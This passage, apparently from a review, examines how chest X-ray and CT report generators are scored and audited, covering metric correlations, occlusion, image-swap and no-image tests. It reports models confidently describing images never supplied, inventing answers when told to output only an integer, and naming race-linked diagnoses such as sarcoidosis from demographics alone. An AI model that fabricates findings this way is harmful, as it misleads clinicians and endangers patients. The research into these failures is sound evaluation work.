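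Labels miss other errors entirely. When Dawidowicz and colleagues changed the location of a finding in 187 reports, for instance from left to right, the average label scores stayed at 1.0 to two digits. CheXbert also has only one label for all support devices. If the patient has a pacemaker and the generator instead describes a breathing tube, both reports are positive for "Support Devices" and the labels agree. This matters particularly for poor images, because so many come from patients with devices. A newer labeller, SRR-BERT, has 55 labels, so it misses fewer errors, but it still misses some.

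Radiologists' uncertainty causes a different problem. One report reproduced in *RadRef* describes pleural thickening that "may be due to a small pleural effusion". To compute F1, researchers have to count the effusion as present or absent. A generator that flatly states an effusion gets full credit if they count it as present, but is marked as inventing a finding if they count it as absent. Neither choice records the actual error, which is that the generator was more certain than the radiologist. In a set of CT reports that radiologists checked for Corbière and colleagues, errors of certainty made up 14% of all errors, second only to invented findings.

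Dawidowicz and colleagues point out that reference reports also contain information that is not in the image, such as treatment details. A generator can match these statements only by guessing, so one with a strong language prior could score better than one that reports only what the image shows.

### Comparisons with radiologists' error counts

Researchers usually validate a score by checking whether it ranks reports in the same order as radiologists' error counts. They measure this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The usual test set, ReXVal, has 50 MIMIC-CXR examinations with four candidate reports each. The candidates are real reports about other patients, chosen because they scored well on BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert or RadGraph. (BERTScore compares words by their numerical representations in a language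 model, so it gives some credit for synonyms.) Six radiologists counted the errors in each candidate.

Three newer sets use other kinds of reports:

- RadEvalExpert, from Xu and colleagues, has 624 reports that three generators wrote for 208 references.
- RadPref, from Baharoon and colleagues, has two candidates for each of 100 references, and three chest radiologists marked the errors.
- MetricEval-BodyCT, from Corbière and colleagues, has 300 CT reports. A language model rewrote real reports and inserted up to seven errors, and two radiologists read each result without knowing which errors it had inserted.

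Corbière and colleagues collected the following values of τ. Those in the ReXVal column are based on all errors, and the others are based only on errors that the radiologists considered clinically significant.

| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| RadGraph | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
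| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between radiologists | 0.81 | not given | 0.77 | 0.40 |

RadMatch comes first in every column, though its developers ran the comparison and built one of the four test sets. The ranking among the older scores is also fairly stable, with error-counting scores above word overlap, but the strength of the correlations varies between test sets. On RadEvalExpert, whose reports come from actual generators, the correlations for BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph are close to zero. Xu and colleagues found that reports in this set with higher label F1 tended to have more significant errors, although the correlation was only 0.07.

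The higher values on ReXVal come partly from pooling reports on different patients. A long report on a very sick patient has more room for error, so a score can match the error counts fairly well by tracking how complicated the case is. *RadRef* shows that report length alone has a τ of 0.55 with the radiologists' error counts, about as high as ROUGE-L. When it compares only reports on the same X-ray and counts only invented and omitted findings, the better report gets the higher ROUGE-L score in 50.2% of pairs and the higher BLEU-4 score in 45.1%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

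*RadRef* also separates invented findings from omitted ones, and some scores track only one of the two. The table gives the percentage of same-image pairs that each score ranked correctly. RadFact, another language-model score, checks whether each statement in one report has support in the other.

| Score | Invented findings | Omitted findings |
|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | 56.2 (chance) | 63.6 |
| RadGraph | 67.2 | 49.7 (chance) |
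| RadFact | 76.9 | 55.8 (chance) |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 |
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 |

"Chance" marks results that are not statistically distinguishable from 50%. With only 50 examinations, the intervals are wide, so small differences between scores are not reliable. Even so, a study that relied on RadGraph could easily miss a rise in omissions, and one that relied on label F1 could miss a rise in inventions.

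Counting only significant errors also has a problem, because radiologists disagree about which errors are significant. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the two readers' counts agreed less for significant errors (τ = 0.40) than for all errors (τ = 0.69). Corbière and colleagues intended every error they inserted to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71% of the invented findings as insignificant, so a score restricted to significant errors would leave most of them out.

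The choice of score also affects which generators look best. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public leaderboard that began with 16 generators and four collections of chest X-rays, including a private one of 10,000 examinations from 67 American sites. It reports eight scores and ranks the generators by RadCliQ, a weighted combination of BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph and the similarity of CheXbert labels. Researchers fitted the weights to radiologists' error counts, which helps to explain RadCliQ's 0.61 on ReXVal, but its figure on RadEvalExpert is only 0.11. None of the eight scores is a separate count of invented or omitted findings.

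### Scores that use the image

Because comparing two texts cannot reveal a finding that both omit, some newer scores use the X-ray as well.

Dawidowicz and colleagues' VLScore uses a model that represents images and reports as points in the same space, with matching pairs close together. The image, the reference and the generated report form a triangle, and a smaller area gives a higher score. On ReXVal its τ was 0.718, compared with 0.515 for RadGraph in the same test. Deleting a disease sentence lowered the average score to 0.69, while deleting an irrelevant one left it at 0.84. VLScore still needs a reference, and if the two reports are identical, the area is zero wherever the image lies, so the score doesn't penalize an omission that both reports share.

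*RadRef* does away with the reference. A vision-language model estimates the probability I that each of 69 findings is present in the X-ray, partly by answering both "Is it present?" and "Is the chest free of it?". A second model writes five descriptions of the image, and the share that mention a finding sets a minimum for I. The score then treats each finding as follows:

- If the report states the finding, it earns I − 0.75.
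- If the report denies the finding, it earns 0.25 − I.
- If the report does not mention the finding, it earns 0.

When the probability of pneumothorax is 0.9, a report gains 0.15 for stating it and loses 0.65 for denying it. Scoring denial much lower than silence fits the clinical risk better than treating both as a missing label. The full score multiplies each result by weights for clinical relevance and the image model's certainty, then divides by the highest possible total for that image.

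On ReXVal this method ranked 73.1% of same-image pairs correctly, excluding ties, and 70.2% when only omissions counted. Replacing the model that reads the image, the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, with its 4-billion-parameter version cut agreement to 43.3%. In a larger sample, 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports scored below zero, meaning worse than an empty report. Nobody checked those cases individually, but the image model was probably wrong in many of them.

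This approach works less well on degraded images because the scoring model receives the same poor image as the generator. Suppose that blur reduces the pneumothorax probability from 0.9 to 0.55. The penalty for denying the pneumothorax then falls from 0.65 to 0.30. With the certainty weights applied, it falls from 0.33 to 0.007 before the final division, assuming the finding is highly relevant and the five descriptions don't raise its weight. The penalty almost disappears even though the denial is just as wrong about the patient. The separate count of invented findings in *RadRef* has a similar limitation, since it includes a statement only if the image model assigns a probability below 0.25. Researchers could avoid both problems by giving the scoring model a good image of the same patient.

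### What to count instead

Counting invented findings per report and the share of actual findings omitted would show the effect of image quality more directly. Both measures need good and poor images of the same patients, such as Zhu and colleagues' retake pairs, with a reference based on the good image. In the effusion example, invented effusions rise from 0.080 per report on good images to 0.096 on poor ones, and the share of actual effusions omitted rises from 70% to 73%.

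It would also help to separate findings that a report denies from those it doesn't mention, and to count statements that part of the image is unreadable. Existing scores treat such caution very differently. *RadRef* tested how often an empty report outscored MAIRA-2's report on 150 examinations, counting ties as half. The rate was 1% for BLEU-4, 10.7% for GREEN, 54.7% for CRIMSON and 90.7% for BERTScore. The BERTScore result is hard to defend as a clinical judgment. A developer who chose models by BLEU-4 or GREEN would mostly favour those that make claims, even when the image supports few of them.

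Counting invented and omitted findings separately has exposed errors in full reports that a single score would have obscured. Corbière and colleagues compared 10 chest X-ray generators and 13 CT generators with a fixed normal report, which contains no invented abnormalities but omits every real one. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report had 2.53 significant errors per patient, compared with 2.28 for MAIRA-2 and 2.08 for CheXagent-2, the best model. On CT, 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset were statistically worse than the fixed report, because the models added more unsupported findings than they correctly reported.

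Some of those additions seem to come from the language prior. The model CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) in 57% of the examinations whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference report did not. Merlin, another model, reported a previous hysterectomy in 84% of all examinations and in 86% of those whose reference report described a prostate.

These results come from ordinary test images, which Corbière and colleagues did not sort by quality. Zhu and colleagues did sort images by quality and reported precision and recall at each level, but the levels contain different patients. Neither study therefore shows how much poor image quality alone changes the rate of invented or omitted findings.

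## Tests that hide the abnormality or exchange the image

When researchers compare reports on good and poor images of different patients, they can't easily tell whether the reports differ because of the image quality or the patients. To avoid this problem, they hide an abnormality or substitute another patient's X-ray, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's statement changes.

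### Hiding a finding from a report generator

*SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to full reports. Its benchmark uses chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR with boxes marking the abnormalities, and adds a disease label to each box. Eight vision-language models wrote reports from the clean images and from versions with regions hidden. Some experiments work at the level of the whole image and others at the level of a single disease.

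The comparison separates two failures. Suppose an X-ray shows a pleural effusion on the right and a pneumothorax on the left, and the researchers cover the effusion. If the new report still lists the effusion, Ruffini and colleagues call this a direct shortcut. If it no longer mentions the pneumothorax, which is still visible, they call this a contextual shortcut.

A direct shortcut is easy to miss in ordinary testing because the patient has an effusion, so the statement counts as correct. In a patient without one, the same shortcut would produce an invented finding. A contextual shortcut produces an omission. In a degraded image, a fault that hides one abnormality could cause the generator to leave out another that is still clearly visible.

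Both kinds of shortcut varied substantially between models and between the two datasets. The models that wrote the best reports from clean images did not necessarily make the statements that depended most on the right region. A hospital that chose a generator by its report score could therefore get one that relies heavily on shortcuts.

In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout removed information at a later stage, after the encoder had turned the X-ray into visual tokens. They used their own implementation of the report generator LLaVA-Rad, which receives 1,369 tokens per image. Averaging all the tokens into one left performance at its baseline, and averaging 14 randomly chosen tokens, about 1% of the total, came close to the same result. Removing the tokens from particular regions caused measurable but modest losses, mostly in the scores based on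 CheXbert labels. They conclude that the model uses the image mainly as a coarse signal, with little fine spatial detail.

This may overstate how little of the image the model needs. Image encoders are usually transformers, which mix information between patches before producing tokens, so a token from the left lung can carry information about the right. Deleting tokens therefore removes less information than blacking out pixels. CheXbert labels also ignore location, so averaging the tokens into one could lose which side an effusion is on with almost no effect on label F1. Blur that destroyed the same detail could also leave the score almost unchanged.

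### Exchanging the patient

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) report a much more detailed audit of question answering, rather than full reports, in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight open-weight systems. Of the questions, 1,852 ask whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the image accurately, and 576 of those sentences contain a planted error.

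Five of the systems receive both the image and the question. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general-purpose models, while MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical ones. Two language models receive only the question, as a control. The last system, a simple classifier on image features from the RAD-DINO encoder, receives only the image.

The main test replaces the X-ray with another patient's and leaves the question unchanged. In a same-label swap, the new patient has the same status for the finding in question. In an opposite-label swap, the status is reversed, so a patient with a pneumothorax gives way to one without. Lotfinia and colleagues then look at the answers that were correct on the original image and compute three measures:

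- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of those answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), or how much more often answers change when the truth changes than when it doesn't.

Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly. After same-label swaps it keeps eight answers and changes two, so its UAR is 80%. After opposite-label swaps it changes five, so its OFR is 50%, and its SSP is 50 − 20 = 30 points. A model that always answers Yes has a UAR of 100%, an OFR of 0% and an SSP of 0. A model that changes half its answers at random after any swap also has an SSP of 0, because its UAR and OFR are both 50%.

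| System | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first four systems use the image, but they repeat about half of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap makes those answers wrong. A repeated Yes is an invented finding in the new patient, and a repeated No is an omitted finding.

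No reader would reach an OFR of 100%, because a program extracted the labels from the reports, and the two radiologists who later answered 200 of these questions agreed with the labels only 86% and 82% of the time. Results also varied widely between findings, which the average does not show. All four systems changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), but three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7% on atelectasis.

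A positive SSP shows that the answer depends on something in the image, but not necessarily on the finding. Patients with a pneumothorax often have a chest drain, for instance, and the swaps match patients only on the finding in the question. When Lotfinia and colleagues restricted the analysis to swaps between images with the same projection, the four systems still had SSPs of 16.1 to 33.5 points, so projection alone does not explain the result.

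All 2,513 of LLaVA-Med-7B's answers were Yes. The team ran a converted copy of this model and did not compare it with the original implementation, so the original might behave differently. Mistral-Small-4-119B answered Yes to only 8.4% of the questions about findings, and its answers changed about equally often under the two swaps. When the team repeated the test on 1,380 questions about X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, every system fell into the same category as before.

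Ordinary accuracy hid these differences. MedGemma-27B-text, one of the text-only controls, scored 55.3% on the full question set without any X-rays, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B at 47.9% and Mistral-Small-4-119B at 46.6%. It answered Yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where every finding was present.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on the Yes questions and the No questions, removes most of this advantage. On the questions that require the image, Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4% and the text-only control scored 53.0%. But on the report sentences alone, neither Gemma-4-26B nor Qwen3-VL-32B was measurably better than the control. This is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use such a model to check a report, because these sentences are the part of the audit closest to report text.

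### Noise in place of the X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues also removed the X-ray or replaced it with a cat photograph or random noise. The noise was one fixed grey image whose pixel values followed a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the real X-rays. The table shows how often each image-using system answered Yes, as a percentage of the questions about findings that it answered.

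| System | Noise | Photograph | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.0 | 0.0 | declined every question |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.5 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 76.6 | 84.0 | not applicable |

Gemma-4-26B often declined to answer, on 840 of the 1,852 noise displays and 1,599 of the photograph displays. Its usual reply to the cat photograph was "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". When the three multimodal systems did answer a question about noise, they always answered No, so they kept only the correct answers that had already been No, 25.1% to 41.3% of the total. The classifier kept 65.1% of its correct answers under noise, Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1% and LLaVA-Med-7B kept all of them.

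The totals behind these percentages overstate the number of independent trials. The noise image was always the same and there were only 14 different questions about findings, so each system received the same 14 inputs repeatedly. The classifier's 76.6% mostly reflects which of its 14 parts happened to respond to this one image, and another noise image might give a different figure.

The classifier and the multimodal systems erred in opposite directions because they reach an answer differently. For each finding, the classifier adds a constant to a weighted sum of 768 image features and converts the total into a probability:

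p = 1 / (1 + e^−(constant + weighted sum))

The model answers Yes if p is at least 50%, and it cannot decline to answer. Its weights come from real X-rays, so nothing keeps the sum near zero when the input is noise. For example, suppose the constant is 0.4. If the noise features add 1.1, the probability is 82% and the model answers Yes. If they subtract 2.0, the probability is 17% and it answers No.

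The training data may also have pushed the constants towards Yes. Lotfinia and colleagues trained the classifier on images labelled as having or lacking a finding and left out those whose reports did not mention it, but radiologists don't always write down what is absent. The training labels marked no image as free of edema, so the team used uncertain cases as negatives.

The multimodal systems choose a word after processing the question and the visual tokens. If the tokens contain nothing that resembles disease, "No" may be the most likely word. Another explanation is that the systems may detect that the picture isn't an X-ray, and Lotfinia and colleagues note that the experiment can't distinguish the two. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "Yes" to 30.5% of the questions with no image and to none with noise, so the language prior alone doesn't explain its answers.

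A system given noise instead of a patient's image can omit a finding or invent one, depending on its default answer and the patient's actual condition. For example, answering No when asked about an effusion is an omission if the patient has one, and answering Yes when asked about a pneumothorax is an invention if the patient doesn't.

The systems' default answers to noise are also a poor guide to their errors on real X-rays. In a balanced set of 200 real cases, the four image-using systems answered Yes in 40% to 49% of the cases where the finding was absent. When shown noise, three of the four said No whenever they gave an answer. A noisy X-ray still shows ribs and a heart, so it falls between these two conditions, and the audit did not test intermediate amounts of noise. A model could easily go from inventing findings to denying them as noise increases.

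A model may identify an image as the wrong one and still answer the question. In an example from Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, two versions of a model were asked "Is the liver normal?" but were given a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal CT scan. The version trained on images and text declined to answer, while the one trained only on text noted the mismatch in its reasoning but still concluded that the liver was normal.

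### Blacking out the marked region

Radiologists had drawn a box around the finding for 452 of the questions. Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out that box, then tried blacking out a rectangle of the same size in the corner of the image farthest from it, and another in an anatomically similar place, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest. The table gives the percentage of correct Yes answers that changed.

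| System | Marked region | Similar place | Far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

Hiding the finding had a larger effect than hiding another region for all four systems, but most answers remained "Yes". For Qwen3-VL-32B, covering a similar place with a rectangle had more than three-quarters of the effect of covering the finding itself.

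Models rarely encounter a black rectangle in training, so some answers may change because the image looks strange. The other rectangles measure this effect imperfectly, because many lung diseases affect both sides and a mirrored rectangle can cover real evidence. Among the three multimodal systems, 11.2% to 18.9% of answers changed when the rectangle was in the mirrored position, compared with 2.8% to 5.5% when it was shifted elsewhere on that side. The two ranges come from different sets of cases, but the gap suggests that the "similar place" column overstates how much the strange appearance affects answers.

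The boxes also miss some of the evidence. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one box and the others stayed visible. Two radiologists checked a sample of 120 boxes; one judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, and the other judged that only 47 did. SHOVIR also depends on boxes, so a finding that is still reported after occlusion might have visible evidence outside the box.

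The test seems cleaner for enlarged hearts, because the radiologists rated every box for this finding as accurate. With the heart hidden, Gemma-4-26B changed 48.0% of its correct answers, MedGemma-1.5-4B 35.1%, Qwen3-VL-32B 3.0% and the classifier 1.0%. However, a tight box around an enlarged heart is also large, so a model could still judge the heart's size from the black area that replaced it.

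A hidden region can also lead a model to omit a finding. *JECT* tested this in models that learn to predict missing parts of chest CT scans.

In every model that *JECT* (2026) covers, hiding a finding moved the prediction towards normal tissue and lowered the estimated probability of the finding by 0.050 to 0.168. Supplying the patient's report restored the finding. These models do not write reports, but a report generator with the same tendency would describe a hidden region as normal unless the accompanying text mentioned an abnormality.

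In the audit, hiding the marked region changed fewer answers on AP images, which are mostly portable, than on PA images for all four systems that used the image. The difference was statistically significant only for Gemma-4-26B, at 21.0% on AP images and 72.1% on PA images. The two groups contain different mixes of findings, so the gap doesn't establish that the model relies less on bedside images.

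Mean confidence was higher for correct answers that stayed the same when the marked region was hidden than for those that changed. It was 99.7% for unchanged answers and 97.9% for changed ones with Gemma-4-26B, and 93.5% and 82.3% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Some of this gap is expected, because a smaller shift in confidence can change an answer near the 50% threshold. Even so, a hospital that accepted only high-confidence answers would tend to keep those that stay the same without the evidence. Mean confidence in wrong answers was also high, ranging from 80.7% to 98.0% across the systems.

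### Radiologists and the same black rectangles

Lotfinia and colleagues had two radiologists read the set of 200 cases, half with the finding and half without. On the original images, the radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. The radiologists saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224, so resolution may explain some of the gap.

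The two radiologists also read the positive cases with regions blacked out, but they did not see the swaps or the noise. When the marked region was hidden, one radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal systems fell between them, at 20.5% to 27.7%, so by this measure alone the models look no more prone to shortcuts than a trained reader.

The instructions explain part of this result. Lotfinia and colleagues asked the radiologists to answer from whatever was still visible when a rectangle hid the relevant part of the chest. A radiologist who sees a chest drain may reasonably suspect a pneumothorax under the rectangle. The rectangles also appeared only on cases where the finding was present, so a reader who noticed the pattern could have answered Yes whenever there was a rectangle. When the analysis included only boxes that one of the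 radiologists had rated as accurate, the two readers' rates rose to 62.2% and 24.4% but remained far apart.

A second set of 80 cases, all with the finding present, shows why the negative cases matter. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% on it by answering Yes every time, while three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%.

Two of the radiologists also tried to explain the answers that Gemma-4-26B or the classifier had given in 22 cases. All but one of these answers were wrong. The radiologists chose from explanations that included poor image quality, a misleading feature in the image and a clear model failure. They agreed on only seven of the 22 cases, so even experts may struggle to tell afterwards whether a poor image caused a particular error.

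### Images without the lungs

Cropping removes part of the anatomy without leaving a black rectangle in the middle of the chest. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran a more extreme test on image classifiers, which output a probability for each disease rather than a report. They trained the classifiers on chest X-rays from PadChest and tested them on images with either the lungs or everything else removed.

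Classifiers trained on full images did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs, for all five conditions tested. With only the lungs visible, their performance on atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia was close to chance or below it. The researchers also trained and tested other classifiers on images from which they had removed a rectangle containing the lungs. These still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that used only the patient's age and sex and the projection reached 0.60.

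Some of the remaining evidence may be legitimate, since part of an effusion can fall outside an outline of the lungs and the heart is visible in some of the masked images. But the pneumonia result is hard to explain that way, and Sourget and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to misleading correlations in the dataset.

A comparable test for a report generator could start with a good X-ray that shows a small pneumothorax at the top of one lung. Researchers would crop off that part and see whether the new report still lists the pneumothorax, rules it out, or notes that the top of the lung is missing. Only the last would be a good report. Zhu and colleagues' quality grades include real cropped images, but they combine cropping with other faults, so they can't isolate the effect of cropping.

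### From yes-or-no answers to a full report

Yes-or-no questions probably overestimate how often generated reports contain invented findings. The question names the finding, whereas a report generator has to raise it without being asked. In the balanced set, the image-using systems wrongly answered Yes 40% to 49% of the time across eight findings. At that rate, a report on a patient with none of the eight would contain three or four invented findings. That seems too many for an ordinary generated report, since MAIRA-2 averaged 2.28 significant errors of all kinds per patient in Corbière and colleagues' comparison.

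Models could omit more findings in reports than in answers to direct questions. A model that recognizes an effusion when asked about it might never mention it in a report, because nothing in the prompt brings it up. An earlier sentence in the report, such as "the lungs are clear", can also make later normal statements more likely, and a test that asks a single question can't capture this effect.

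Small changes in the prompt also affect the answers. When Lotfinia and colleagues dropped the instruction to reply with a single word, Gemma-4-26B gave a usable Yes or No to only 54.2% of the questions about marked findings, and Mistral-Small-4-119B to 0.2%. Mistral mostly wrote explanations that exceeded the length limit. Since wording can change the form of the answer this much, the rates from one prompt are unlikely to hold exactly for a report.

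The swap test is also less useful for a generator that receives only an image, because replacing the image is the same as running an ordinary test on another patient. It becomes informative when the generator also receives text, such as a clinical history or an earlier report. Researchers could keep the text and exchange the X-ray for one with the opposite finding. If the generated report still matched the text, the finding would have come from the text.

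Hiding a region works with any report generator, but a black rectangle only crudely imitates a poor-quality X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest editing the X-ray to remove the finding without changing how the rest of the image looks. This would avoid the unnatural cue of the rectangle, provided the editing software didn't introduce new details.

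## Findings described when no image was supplied

A missing X-ray is the most extreme case of a degraded image. Anything the model then writes about the patient's chest comes from its language prior and the prompt, so any correct finding is a guess. Researchers have mainly tested this on general-purpose models that answered questions or gave a diagnosis, and little of the evidence concerns full reports.

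### How often models describe a missing image

To measure how often models produce mirages, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, brain MRI, licence plates and paintings. One question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The team sent the questions without images and did not tell the models that anything was missing.

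The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average across the categories, they confidently described a missing image in more than 60% of their answers. When the team added an instruction of a kind common in model evaluations, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," most models described the missing image in 90% to 100% of their answers.

These rates depend on a rough automatic judgment. GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, checked whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and every other answer counted as a mirage. A refusal on safety grounds could therefore count as a mirage, while a detailed false description that included the word "possibly" might not. The rate for any single category is also imprecise. If a model produced mirages on six of the ten chest X-ray questions, the 95% interval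 for its true rate would be about 26% to 88%.

Asadi and colleagues tested the models through the programming interfaces that software developers use, and noticed that the same companies' consumer apps flagged a missing image more often. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed most of that difference. Hospital software would probably connect through a programming interface, and it might add a line like this automatically even when the upload had failed.

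In one published example, GPT-5 was asked to interpret a chest X-ray and say whether anything was abnormal. It wrote a findings section describing a normal heart, clear lungs, no pleural effusion and no visible pneumothorax, followed by an impression of no acute abnormality. This report would wrongly rule out a pneumothorax if the patient had one. For a healthy patient, it would probably get a perfect label F1 score, because both it and the radiologist's report would be labelled "No Finding".

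### Diagnoses without an image

Asadi and colleagues also looked at which diseases a model names when it receives no image. They gave Gemini-3-Pro a prompt stating that one image was attached, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. The prompt named one of five image types: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a pathology slide or a skin mole. They ran each version 200 times, changing only the random seed, for a total of 1,000 answers.

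For every image type, "Normal" and "No diagnosis found" were among the most frequent results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. "No diagnosis found" covers answers that mentioned the missing image, refusals on safety grounds and empty replies. The paper shows the chest X-ray results in a chart but gives no percentages for them in the text. It highlights melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack as urgent diagnoses, which fit the skin, pathology and ECG prompts better than the chest X-ray prompt.

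Asadi and colleagues call this a bias towards pathology. That description is hard to dispute for skin moles, because most are harmless, but it is less clear for hospital chest X-rays. In the poor images that Zhu and colleagues graded, only 11% to 14% of patients had no finding, so a model that guessed according to those rates would also name a disease most of the time. The prompt also asked for a diagnosis, which makes "normal" a less natural answer.

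GPT-5, given a different prompt and no image, wrote a normal report instead of inventing abnormalities. A missing image can therefore lead to invented or omitted findings, depending on both the model and the wording of the prompt.

### Prompts that assume a readable image

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without their images, under two prompts. In "mirage mode", they used the same prompt as if the image were there. In "guess mode", they also told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. The questions came from two medical and scientific benchmarks, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and from MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects.

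The model had the same information about the question in both modes, but its accuracy fell in most categories when it was told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was higher in mirage mode in 23 subjects, lower in five and equal in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model answers cautiously when told to guess, and otherwise behaves as if it had an image and draws on subtler patterns in the question. They acknowledge that they inferred this mechanism rather than observed it. The request for a reason could also have changed the answers, and the comparison covers only one model.

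If the result holds more widely, developers who choose prompts by benchmark accuracy would tend to keep those that assume an image is present, which are also the prompts that produce mirages.

Strict output formats may add to the problem. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of GPT-5.2 Thinking on questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. The model was at first more likely than its predecessors to make up answers. OpenAI traced part of this to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed when it should have declined to answer.

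A prompt for a report generator usually contains both assumptions. It requests the findings on "this" X-ray, and it may require an entry for the heart, the lungs and the pleura. A model that follows such a template has no obvious place to write that the lung bases are unreadable. Adding a field for unreadable areas seems a sensible precaution, but neither experiment used poor scans, so their results can't show how much it would help.

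The text of a question can also give away the answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it beat every general-purpose multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. This result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about radiology, since multiple-choice options contain clues that a request for a report doesn't. But a report generator often does receive a line or two about the patient.

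### Age, sex and race in the prompt

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested how much effect such a line has by itself on three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released later versions, which neither study covers. Each model received no image, only the prompt from the Gemini-3-Pro experiment with an added sentence such as "I am a 32-year-old Black woman."

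Vohra combined two ages, two sexes and three racial descriptions (white, Black and brown) into 12 patient descriptions, and added a neutral prompt without one. With three image types and 100 runs of each prompt, the three models produced 11,700 answers. The models had to fill in a form with fields for whether an image was present, the main diagnosis and the reasoning, but they could leave the diagnosis empty.

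GPT-5.4 named a disease for each of the 12 patients. The table gives its most common diagnosis for the chest X-ray prompt and the percentage of the 100 runs that produced it. Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often enlarges the lymph nodes in the chest, and COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

| Patient | White | Black | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 32 | pneumothorax, 54% | sarcoidosis, 77% | sarcoidosis, 31% |
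| Woman, 32 | sarcoidosis, 53% | sarcoidosis, 77% | sarcoidosis, 30% |
| Man, 65 | COPD, 41% | sarcoidosis, 34% | pulmonary edema, 18% |
| Woman, 65 | hiatal hernia, 43% | sarcoidosis, 34% | pulmonary edema, 19% |

With the neutral prompt, GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis in only 11% of runs, most often pneumonia. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to give one for most patients but named sarcoidosis in 43% of runs for the young Black man and 13% for the young Black woman. One of its answers described the disease as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined. On chest X-rays, its highest rate of giving a diagnosis was about 6%, with the neutral prompt, and its usual answer with that prompt was "normal".

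Vohra measured the effect of each description with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 if two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have no answer in common:

JSD = H(average of the two distributions) − average of their two H values

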